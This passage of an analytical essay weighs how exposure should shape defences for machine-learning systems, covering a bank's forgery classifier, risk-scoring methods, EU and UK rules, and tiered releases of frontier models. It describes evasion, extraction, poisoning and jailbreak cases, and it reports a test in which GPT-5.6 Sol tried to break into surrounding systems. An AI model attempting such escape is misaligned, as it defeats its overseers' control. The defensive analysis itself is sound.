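Evasion gets a medium rating in the branch because customers choose which documents to hand over, which exposes the classifier indirectly even though only clerks can query it. But a forger has to turn up in person and risks arrest with every failed attempt. Partners can send many more queries, but the bank knows who they are. In the app, a forger can make repeated attempts from home under stolen names.

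Extraction is a more serious threat here than in Microsoft's table, because forgers could practise on a copy of the model without the bank noticing. The usual commercial loss from copying is minor by comparison.

The risk of poisoning depends on how the bank updates the model. If it retrains on the documents it receives, a forger whose first attempt succeeds may teach the model to accept similar forgeries. NCSC points out that this kind of continual learning also hinders attackers, because the model keeps changing. It advises operators to test each update as if it were a new model. The bank could keep most of the benefit of continual learning by retraining often, but only on documents its staff have checked.

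### Choosing measures and recording what remains

| Deployment | Measures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | The clerk examines the document too; no scores on screen; logging | A forgery good enough to fool both the clerk and the model |
| Partners | Named keys; decisions only; daily query limit; the right to audit | A dishonest employee or stolen key, used slowly |
| Public app | Decisions only; limits per person and device; live capture; training on known kinds of forgery; staff check a random sample | A forger with many stolen identities finds a design that passes, then reuses it |

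The bank should write down who accepted each remaining risk and what would make them reconsider. Microsoft suggests repeating its assessment once or twice a year, but the bank should also repeat it whenever exposure changes, for example when a product team adds confidence scores to the partner interface.

An organisation may also decide not to follow a recommendation. If adversarial training makes the app reject too many honest customers, the bank might send doubtful cases to a clerk instead. Microsoft allows such compensating controls, even for a critical risk.

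### When harm outweighs exposure

Suppose that a nuclear power station uses the same classifier to check visitors' documents. Only a few guards can query it, and hardly anybody has a reason to attack it. If protection depended on exposure alone, the classifier would get at most the same measures as the branch tool. The following figures are illustrative.

| | Public app | Power station |
|---|---|---|
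| Forgeries presented per year | 1,000 | 0.01 (one per century) |
| Chance that one passes | 2% | 20% |
| Average harm if it passes | $5,000 | $500 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100,000 | $1 million |

The station faces one hundred-thousandth as many attacks but ten times the expected harm. Microsoft's criteria would rate it critical because it supports critical infrastructure. Confirming every visit with the visitor's employer would reduce expected harm to $50,000 if it caught 95% of the forgeries that the classifier missed. This check would be far too slow for a public app, but the station has few visitors. Low exposure can therefore make strong protection more practical, which is a reason to use more of it when the harm would be severe.

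An average also doesn't show how bad a single successful attack would be. The bank can absorb twenty $5,000 frauds a year, but no amount of money would make up for a sabotaged reactor, so the station may reasonably spend much more on protection than its expected loss.

### Scoring attacks on a network

Ratings assigned by hand depend on who assigns them. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) tried to make such ratings more consistent by asking eight experts to compare attack features two at a time. For example, the experts judged which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to obtain. The researchers turned the answers into weights and scored each attack's severity as a weighted average over its features.

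| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using labels only | 7.9 |
| Evasion using scores | 7.6 |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 6.9 |
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the model | 5.6 |

Attacks that require less access score higher. The experts gave the most weight to what the attacker needs, and less to the attack's impact or success rate. The "severity score" is therefore closer to a measure of likelihood than of harm. It also describes the attack in general, so it is the same for the branch tool and the app.

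The specific deployment enters through an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an attacker could reach a goal. Bitton and colleagues define the risk of reaching a point *a* on the map as

risk(*a*) = impact(*a*) × likelihood(*a*)

If an attacker has to complete several steps in turn, the likelihoods multiply. If two independent routes lead to the same point, with likelihoods *L*₁ and *L*₂, the combined likelihood is

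1 − (1 − *L*₁)(1 − *L*₂)

Each weakness gets a likelihood of 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71. Among ordinary software flaws, the easiest to exploit get 0.71. For attacks on the model itself, the printed formula gives the best-performing attacks the lowest likelihood, but the worked example gives them the highest, which is surely what was intended.

The demonstration network has a prediction service that anyone on the internet can query. An attacker can evade the model with one attack of medium performance, which has a likelihood of about 0.61 and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is 0.2. An attacker can also exploit flaws in a web server and a database to reach the training data and poison it. The impact is twice as high, at 0.66, but this route takes three steps, so the risk is only 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or 0.1. An operator should therefore deal with the exposed prediction service first.

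With the same values, the bank's public app would also score 0.2. To query the branch tool from outside, an attacker would first have to break into two servers, so the tool's risk would be 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.33, or 0.09. An assessor who mapped only the computer network would miss the counter, where customers hand over documents of their choice. If a forger working without feedback has a likelihood of 0.35, the two routes together have a likelihood of 0.52, and the branch tool's risk rises to 0.17, nearly the same as the app's.

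Much of that similarity arises because the formula has no term for how many people can attempt an attack. A single partner with an access key scores the same as a million app users. Clymer and colleagues' safety case for misuse includes the number of attempts, and attack graphs would need a similar count to measure exposure fully.

Bitton and colleagues validated the weights by measuring how well the eight experts agreed, which was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They count anything above 0.6 as strong. They had also asked experts who contradicted themselves to revise their answers. High agreement makes it less likely that another panel would produce very different scores, but the eight experts could still share a mistaken belief.

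### FRAME

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method designed for system owners who know their system well but know little about attacks. The owner picks a threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about the system, the attacker's opportunities and the possible harm. A language model adapts the questions to the system, and software completes the assessment.

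For each attack *a*, the software multiplies together the scores of all the conditions the attack needs, each between 0 and 1. It does this separately for digital attacks, such as uploading an altered file, and physical ones, such as holding a printed forgery up to the camera. After taking logarithms, it rescales the results to run from 0 to 1, which gives a feasibility *F*. It then estimates a success rate *R* from published experiments on similar systems and calculates

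*L* = 1 − (1 − *F*·*R* for digital attacks)(1 − *F*·*R* for physical attacks)

*I* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…

*S* = 10 × *L* × *I*

where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on rate the harms the attack could cause, and *S* is the final risk score out of 10. The printed formula for *I* lacks the opening "1 −". Without it, the score would fall as the harm rose, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.

The software bases exposure on two answers, one about how easily the threat actor can submit inputs and one about how much the model returns. If the actor sees only decisions, the software sets the scores of white-box and score-based attacks to zero. Transfer and label-only attacks remain on the list because they have separate entries.

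Suppose a forger's digital attack on the bank's app has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 40%, the physical attack has 0.5 and 20%, and the harm is 0.75. Then *L* is 1 − 0.68 × 0.90, or 0.39, and the risk score is 2.9. In the branch, the forger can't upload anything, so only the physical attack remains and the score falls to 0.75.

The rescaling makes other comparisons between deployments unreliable. If the software takes its lowest and highest values from the system under assessment, as the formula implies, the easiest attack on that system always gets a feasibility of 1, however well the system is guarded. FRAME is therefore better suited to ranking the threats to one deployment than to deciding which of two deployments needs more protection.

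The success rates also reflect the biases of the research literature. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers, and white-box attacks for 52% of the records. The focus on computer vision suits the document classifier fairly well, but real forgers may prefer methods that no researcher has tested. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the rates from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

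FRAME can also rescore a system to account for a defence. In one test case, a model that ranks product reviews, the top threat was evasion, with a score of 5.984. Adversarial training cut evasion's success rate to 30%, so FRAME multiplied the score by 0.3, lowering it to 1.795, and an attack that slows the system down became the top threat. Multiplying this way overstates the benefit because the original score already includes a success rate. If a defence had no effect and an attack still succeeded 60% of the time, FRAME would cut the attack's score by 40% anyway. Recalculating the score with the new success rate in place of the old one would avoid this.

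To validate the method, Shapira and colleagues applied it to six real systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system. The people who worked on each system consistently agreed that the top-ranked attacks were the greatest risks. Three outside experts rated the overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the experts discussed each case as a group after reading FRAME's results, which probably made agreement more likely. The test would have been more convincing if they had ranked the threats themselves first. They identified one omission, a question about how many queries an attack needs, which is one of the main parts of exposure.

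### What current rules require

Official rules differ in whether they mention exposure at all.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Where exposure enters |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Duties for developers who offer an interface to outsiders |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Follows the UK code |
| NIST taxonomy | Reference work | Attackers' access and knowledge |
| NIST control overlays | Voluntary guidance | Indirectly, through the type of use |
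| OWASP AI Exchange | Voluntary guidance | The route by which an attack arrives |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems | Only through "relevant circumstances" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law for the most capable general-purpose models | Reach can affect which models it covers |

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest to a rule about exposure. It says developers who offer an interface to external customers or collaborators should apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of access. They should also check that the model's answers don't let users reconstruct its private features or training data. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification and later a European Standard on the code. Under either document, the bank would need such controls for its partner interface but would have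 to decide for itself how strict they should be.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes attacks but sets no requirements. NIST's control overlays select and adapt measures from its general catalogue of security controls. NIST organises them by type of use, such as generative AI assistants and AI agents, so an operator still has to allow for who can reach the system. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, separates threats that arrive through normal use of a model from those that arise during development or through conventional attacks on a running system. This helps an assessor notice that closing a public interface addresses only some of these threats.

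Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or performance. It names poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Exposure is a relevant circumstance, but the article doesn't name it. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

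The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use. Its list leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be and, at borders, the verification of travel documents. The bank's classifier would therefore probably fall outside Article 15, even in a public app with millions of users. An internal tool that screens job applications would have to comply, although only a few recruiters can query it. The classification follows severity more closely than exposure, but it leaves a large gap in coverage for lower-risk uses that are highly exposed.

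Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The duties don't vary with access, but the number of users can affect whether they apply. The European Commission can designate models below the computing threshold, and its criteria include the number of business customers and registered users. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

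### Managing the risk without a robust model

These rules leave open whether an operator should change the model or the system around it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should change the system. They use "robust machine learning" to mean models that attackers can't easily fool, such as those with adversarial training.

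Their case starts from a cost comparison. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes only its usual errors. Leaving out training costs, the robust model is worth having when

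*p* · *c*ₐ · (*A* − *z*) > (1 − *p*) · *c*ₙ · *z*

The left side is the loss the operator avoids from attacks, and the right side is the loss from extra mistakes on honest inputs. If all errors are equally harmful, the condition reduces to *pA* > *z*. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of predictions, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy. Goodfellow used this threshold, which assumes the defence works as well as possible. Real defences stop fewer attacks, so the condition is harder to meet in practice.

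If training for robustness adds *D* to the cost of each prediction, and all errors cost the same, robustness pays only if an error costs more than *D*/(*pA* − *z*). Suppose the bank spends an extra $100,000 on training, loses 2 points of accuracy, and finds that 5% of documents are attacks. Spread over a million checks in the app, this adds 10 cents to each, and robustness pays if an error costs more than about $3.60. Spread over 10,000 checks in the branches, it adds $10 to each, and an error has to cost more than about $360. Wider use therefore strengthens the case for a robust model, even if the share of attacks stays the same.

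Raff and colleagues say that robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. They may be overstating the difference, because adversarial training with ten gradient steps takes only about eleven times as much.

They then judge how realistic each attack is at each level of access.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
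| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that other tools, mainly differential privacy, can deal with the attack. White-box attacks are "impractical" because somebody with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, an intruder who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could simply change the patient's record. The remaining threat is evasion by attackers with limited knowledge. The paper cites tests under realistic conditions in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

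For evasion, they recommend making the model harder to reach, for example by requiring a credit card or an access key. They also recommend retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and adding rules that don't depend on machine learning. After examining the fraud against the Chinese tax office's face recognition, they conclude that registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key would have been safer. Similarly, the bank's app could read the digitally signed data on the chip in many passports instead of relying on a photograph. The bank would still need the classifier for older documents without chips.

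Random audits help the operator estimate *p*. If staff check *n* randomly chosen predictions and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 3/*n* of all predictions. This works only if staff can recognise an attack, which is doubtful for an excellent forgery.

#### Who needs robustness anyway

Raff and colleagues limit their advice to the average company. They exempt

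- governments and their suppliers, which may face other states,
- banks and other targets where a successful attack pays well,
- companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

They also see a strong case for robustness when attackers have stolen the model or its data, or when customers receive the model itself. In one of their cases, researchers took apart Cylance's antivirus product, which anyone could buy, and used what they learned to disguise malware. Robust methods were among the few workable remedies because attackers could study the product on their own computers. This exemption depends directly on exposure, while the others depend mainly on who would attack and what they would gain.

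The bank is therefore exempt, although one of its car-hire partners might not be if it ran its own classifier. Exempt organisations are still advised to assess all their models, make those at highest risk more robust, and reduce the risk by other means.

The most serious objection is that a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues raise it themselves with the example of a loan. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, and a court can order repayment, but a fraudster moves the money abroad. If the bank's ordinary model is 95% accurate and a robust model is 2 percentage points less accurate, then by their formula the robust model is worth using only when attacks exceed 2.1% of predictions, assuming attacks and ordinary errors cost the same. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about one prediction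 in 4,650. To be confident that attacks were rarer than that, the bank would have to audit about 14,000 predictions and find no attacks.

They reply that high costs alone don't justify robustness, because the attack also has to be likely, and most companies can make it unlikely more cheaply by changing the system. This is convincing for a sales forecasting model that only employees can query. It is weaker for a public service, where the operator can't measure *p* well and attackers can adapt to any gate it builds. They partly concede this by advising even the average company to include robustness in its long-term plans, because attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest option as companies improve their ordinary security.

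### Comparison with later incidents

No published study seems to compare these methods' ratings with the attacks that followed. Bitton and colleagues relied on a demonstration network and agreement between experts, and Shapira and colleagues relied on the opinions of system owners and experts. Raff and colleagues examined eight published cases, but these had already happened, and they used them to illustrate their advice.

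As a rough check, the distillation campaigns of 2026 support the ratings of Bitton and colleagues, who gave model extraction through queries their highest score, and Microsoft, which rated it as likely. Microsoft's low rating for impact seems less suitable for a company whose main asset is its model. In the campaigns, companies that could build their own models collected about 190 million exchanges from Claude. Raff and colleagues had doubted that anybody would steal a model when they could build their own, and pointed out that a copy always trails the original. They mistakenly treated copying and building as alternatives, when a developer can use another model's answers to improve its own.

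The evidence on evasion is more mixed. All the methods rate it as realistic, and criminals have fooled face recognition and identity checks. But they used wigs and tampered cameras, while FRAME takes its success rates from academic experiments. An operator can therefore follow a method that ranks the right threat first and still choose the wrong defence.

A few famous cases can't validate a rating system, because companies publish only some of the attacks they notice. A proper test would rate a few hundred deployed systems in advance, follow them for several years, and check whether those with higher ratings suffered more attacks. All the systems would need equally good monitoring, or the best-monitored ones would appear to be the most attacked. Insurers may be best placed to run this test, because their customers have a reason to report losses to them.

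In the meantime, the bank could commission 200 forged documents and submit them in the branch, through a partner and in the app. If 30 passed in the app and 28 in the branch, the bank would know that the clerks added less protection than the assessment assumed. The test would replace one of the guesses in the table with a measurement, though it wouldn't show how many criminals will try to use forgeries.

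## How developers have matched access to safeguards when releasing models

Developers of large language models release new ones every few months, so they can't wait for somebody to check a rating method against years of incidents. For each model, they must decide who may use it and which safeguards each group needs. Their published decisions are the best available record of how operators match protection to exposure when a mistake could cause severe harm.

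### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text, but published the weights of only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the largest version to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August while watching for misuse, a procedure known as staged release. By August, two graduate students had already trained and published a model about as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

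Staging lets a developer stop before the next step, but it can't recall the versions that are already out.

Meta tried a different restriction in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of models. It gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, under a non-commercial licence. Somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Within the month, a team at Stanford had turned the smallest version into a chatbot for less than $600. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next generation.

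Sharing weights with a vetted group is fragile because one leak is enough. If *n* people hold a copy and each leaks it with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1,000 holders each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights (invented numbers), the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. To keep it below 10%, each holder's chance of leaking would have to be less than about 1 in 9,500. The developers in the 2026 cases instead kept the weights and vetted people for access to an interface, where they can cancel a leaked password.

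### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security teams and providers of critical software under Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said it would offer such abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

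That took about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. They were the same model, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

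Falling back to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, since a wrongly flagged student still gets a decent answer. An operator can therefore justify a stricter filter than if it refused every flagged request. Anthropic deliberately set its filter to catch some harmless requests, and reported that it triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in a reward programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

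Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. An operator can restrict access only by attributes it has already verified, and otherwise has to keep a model available to all its customers or suspend it for all of them.

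The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor lapse because Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but others can check it by giving those models the same tasks.

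On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

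Anthropic changed the restrictions again in September, when it replaced the two models with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public version may now search for vulnerabilities, although it still passes requests for exploits, penetration tests and scans of compiled programs to an Opus model. Less than three months after the June suspension, the public product therefore allowed the behaviour that had led to it, apart from the one demonstration. Programmers using Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Some of that reduction comes from the looser rule, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifiers became.

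Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain American organisations. Anthropic based access on profession as well as trust. A life scientist who passes verification gets looser biology filters, but all other safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, stay in place.

### Getting into a tier

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company made the change because its public models block most cybersecurity work, which also hinders defenders. The programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), gives the rules in unusual detail and lists a newer model, Mythos 5.2, among those covered.

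| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
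| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. Red Team applicants must also prove that they do this work for a living. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

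The applicant then accepts contract terms. Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent research into flaws in other people's systems, such as for a reward programme. A security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. Its clients may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they may not prompt the model themselves.

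After approval, an administrator switches on the looser filters for particular teams. If the organisation exceeds its limit on users in Anthropic's console, all its teams lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to check for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of how much difference the tiers make. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each.

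| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

The model was the same in every row, so the filters account for nearly all the difference in results. Someone who stole a Defense account would gain much less than someone who stole a Red Team account, which supports the looser checks for the lower tier. But the challenges test whether the model can complete an attack, not whether a skilled person can disguise the request, so the first two rows probably understate what a determined attacker could get.

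### Where the checks can fail

Identity checks establish who somebody is, but not what they will do. A qualified tester can be bribed, and a criminal can register a company and wait a year. Filters can't always distinguish an authorised attack on a company's network from a malicious one, because the two may look identical. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model receives only the commands, not evidence of that approval.

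Stolen credentials let attackers bypass identity checks. Keys for the Defense Access tier now expire after seven days. Under that rule, the criminals who used a company's stolen AI access key for about three weeks would have had access for at most a week, unless they could also steal each replacement. From 15 December 2026, the tier requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer accepts long-lived keys.

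Resale is harder to prevent by technical means. The networks of fraudulent accounts behind the distillation campaigns relayed requests from strangers, and a verified firm could do the same. Anthropic's contract forbids resale, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports a similar ban in Google's programme. A contract deters a real company much more than a shell company that its owner plans to abandon, because the real company has a reputation and money to lose.

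Logging also has gaps. Some customers are allowed to use the programme without Anthropic keeping their data. Under a planned system, eligible companies will store the records in their own cloud accounts, and by default their own staff will do any human review. This protects trade secrets, but the person reviewing a dishonest employee's records may be a colleague or that same employee.

These weaknesses matter less when there are few users. Suppose a programme has 10,000 verified users, and an unauthorised person gains control of one account in a thousand each year. The operator would have ten cases to find, few enough for its staff to investigate each one. At the same rate, a public service with 100 million users would have 100,000 cases.

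### Astra and Argon

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed development.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

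OpenAI first gave the advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) describes as a handful of partners. A wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. The general version, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, refuses advanced cyber requests.

The restriction interrupted honest users' work. OpenAI had warned before the launch that its checks might stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a customer's program started through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported the risk of false alarms.

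Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first withheld it from the public, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Only approved teams at organisations vetted under its Fairwind programme for cyber defenders could use it. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* says the company would use the testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before expanding access. Argon was already designed to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In early testing it had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use, which Google said earlier frontier models had missed.

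Google planned to give paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers access next. At the start of October, it had not set a date for a general launch, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026). On 13 October, Google published an account of its safety work on the model, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

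### Judging a release by what followed

An uneventful restricted release doesn't show that the restriction prevented harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a wider release. The months after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview were quiet, but if Anthropic had given the model to everyone in April, criminals might have caused a disaster, or they might have done little that they couldn't do already.

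GPT-2 is easier to judge because OpenAI eventually published all of it. No wave of machine-written propaganda followed that anyone could trace to the full model, so the original fear was probably exaggerated. Even this evidence is imperfect, because by November other people had built similar models and had nine months to prepare.

More cases will only slowly improve estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If ten comparable releases pass without a catastrophe, the chance of one at each release could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.74^10 is about 5%. A developer therefore has to rely mainly on tests before release to assess this risk. The cases are more useful for estimating how often smaller, frequent outcomes occur, such as false alarms, stolen accounts and vulnerabilities found.

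### What the developers' frameworks require

The three companies have written policies that are supposed to settle such decisions in advance. Under each policy, the company first assesses what a model can do, and then whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned form of deployment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest about when safeguards must be in place. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, so the company delayed parts of Astra's training before anyone outside the company could use the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the risks of developing and testing such models internally. In a simulated test, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs when its safeguards were off, while Astra never did.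 An operator that set protection by outside exposure alone would have given both models very little protection during internal development.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sorts models into risk tiers. The company's tests found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 in biology but still below the next tier, so the company kept the same safeguards. Within a tier, the safeguards depend on how the model is deployed, with stricter filters for the public than for verified users. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would keep 30 days of data on all use of its models at this level by any customer, but it has since allowed exemptions.

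Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further measures, detect when a model reaches them, and have a plan ready to reduce the risk. Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest. The February 2025 version required a company body to accept a safety case before a model that had reached such a level became generally available, which left more room for limited trials.

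Capability determines how much risk the developer has to remove, and the form of access determines which safeguards can remove it, so protection does not simply rise with the number of users. Almost none of the measures in these cases would work for open weights, so a developer would have to show that the model is not dangerous even after hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. A model that had reached one of the dangerous levels would fail that test almost by definition.

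The main weakness of the frameworks is that each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. The June dispute also exposed a gap, since the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools,
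- how many kinds of attack it helps with,
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack,
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The first two criteria are mostly about severity and the last two about likelihood. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A shared scale could make the next decision less abrupt, provided someone other than the developer can check the scores.

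### The dispute over restriction

The main arguments for restricted release are reversibility and scale. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, add a classifier and bring it back. If the reported weakness had been as serious as the government feared, being able to do this would have mattered far more than the lost weeks of service, and it would not have been possible if the weights had been open. Scale matters because anyone can use a public model, so every possible attacker can exploit a mistake in its safeguards at once.

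Critics reply that attackers don't apply for access, while many defenders can't qualify for it. Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, and demand has pushed its reviews past the two-week target. The organisations best able to complete the paperwork also tend to have good security teams already. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged part of this problem in October, when it described severe shortages of resources among operators of critical infrastructure and volunteers who maintain free software. It offered open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. These scans give defenders a powerful model's results without access to the model itself, which is a sensible compromise where a scan is all they need.

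With access restricted, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high-severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of only some partners. But vulnerabilities remain open to attack until they are repaired, and the company also says it has not reduced cyber risk enough.

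This matters because the head start is temporary. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it predicted that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner". If open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, as the UK AI Security Institute's report suggests, defenders would have to repair between about 4,100 and 8,300 of those serious vulnerabilities a month to finish before open models catch up. Critics conclude that restricting access only postpones the problem. The benefit of restricting access therefore depends on how quickly people install repairs, which the developer doesn't control.

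Concentration of power is a more fundamental objection. A few American companies, partly in consultation with one government, now decide which hospitals, banks and power companies may use the strongest defensive tools. For a time in 2026, a foreign company could not get Mythos 5 however trustworthy it was. The developers also profit from these decisions. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to treat access as a premium product. This is a good reason to let someone else review the restrictions, even if they are necessary. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers and for a transparent process for government involvement in releases.

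Withholding a model's weights also limits outside scrutiny, because researchers can study open weights without anyone's permission. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send queries may find failures but can do little to rule them out. They can't calculate gradients to search for weaknesses, fine-tune the model to reveal hidden abilities, or trace a bad answer to its cause. The experiments on image classifiers support their argument, since attackers with the weights found far more failures in the adversarially trained model than attackers without them.

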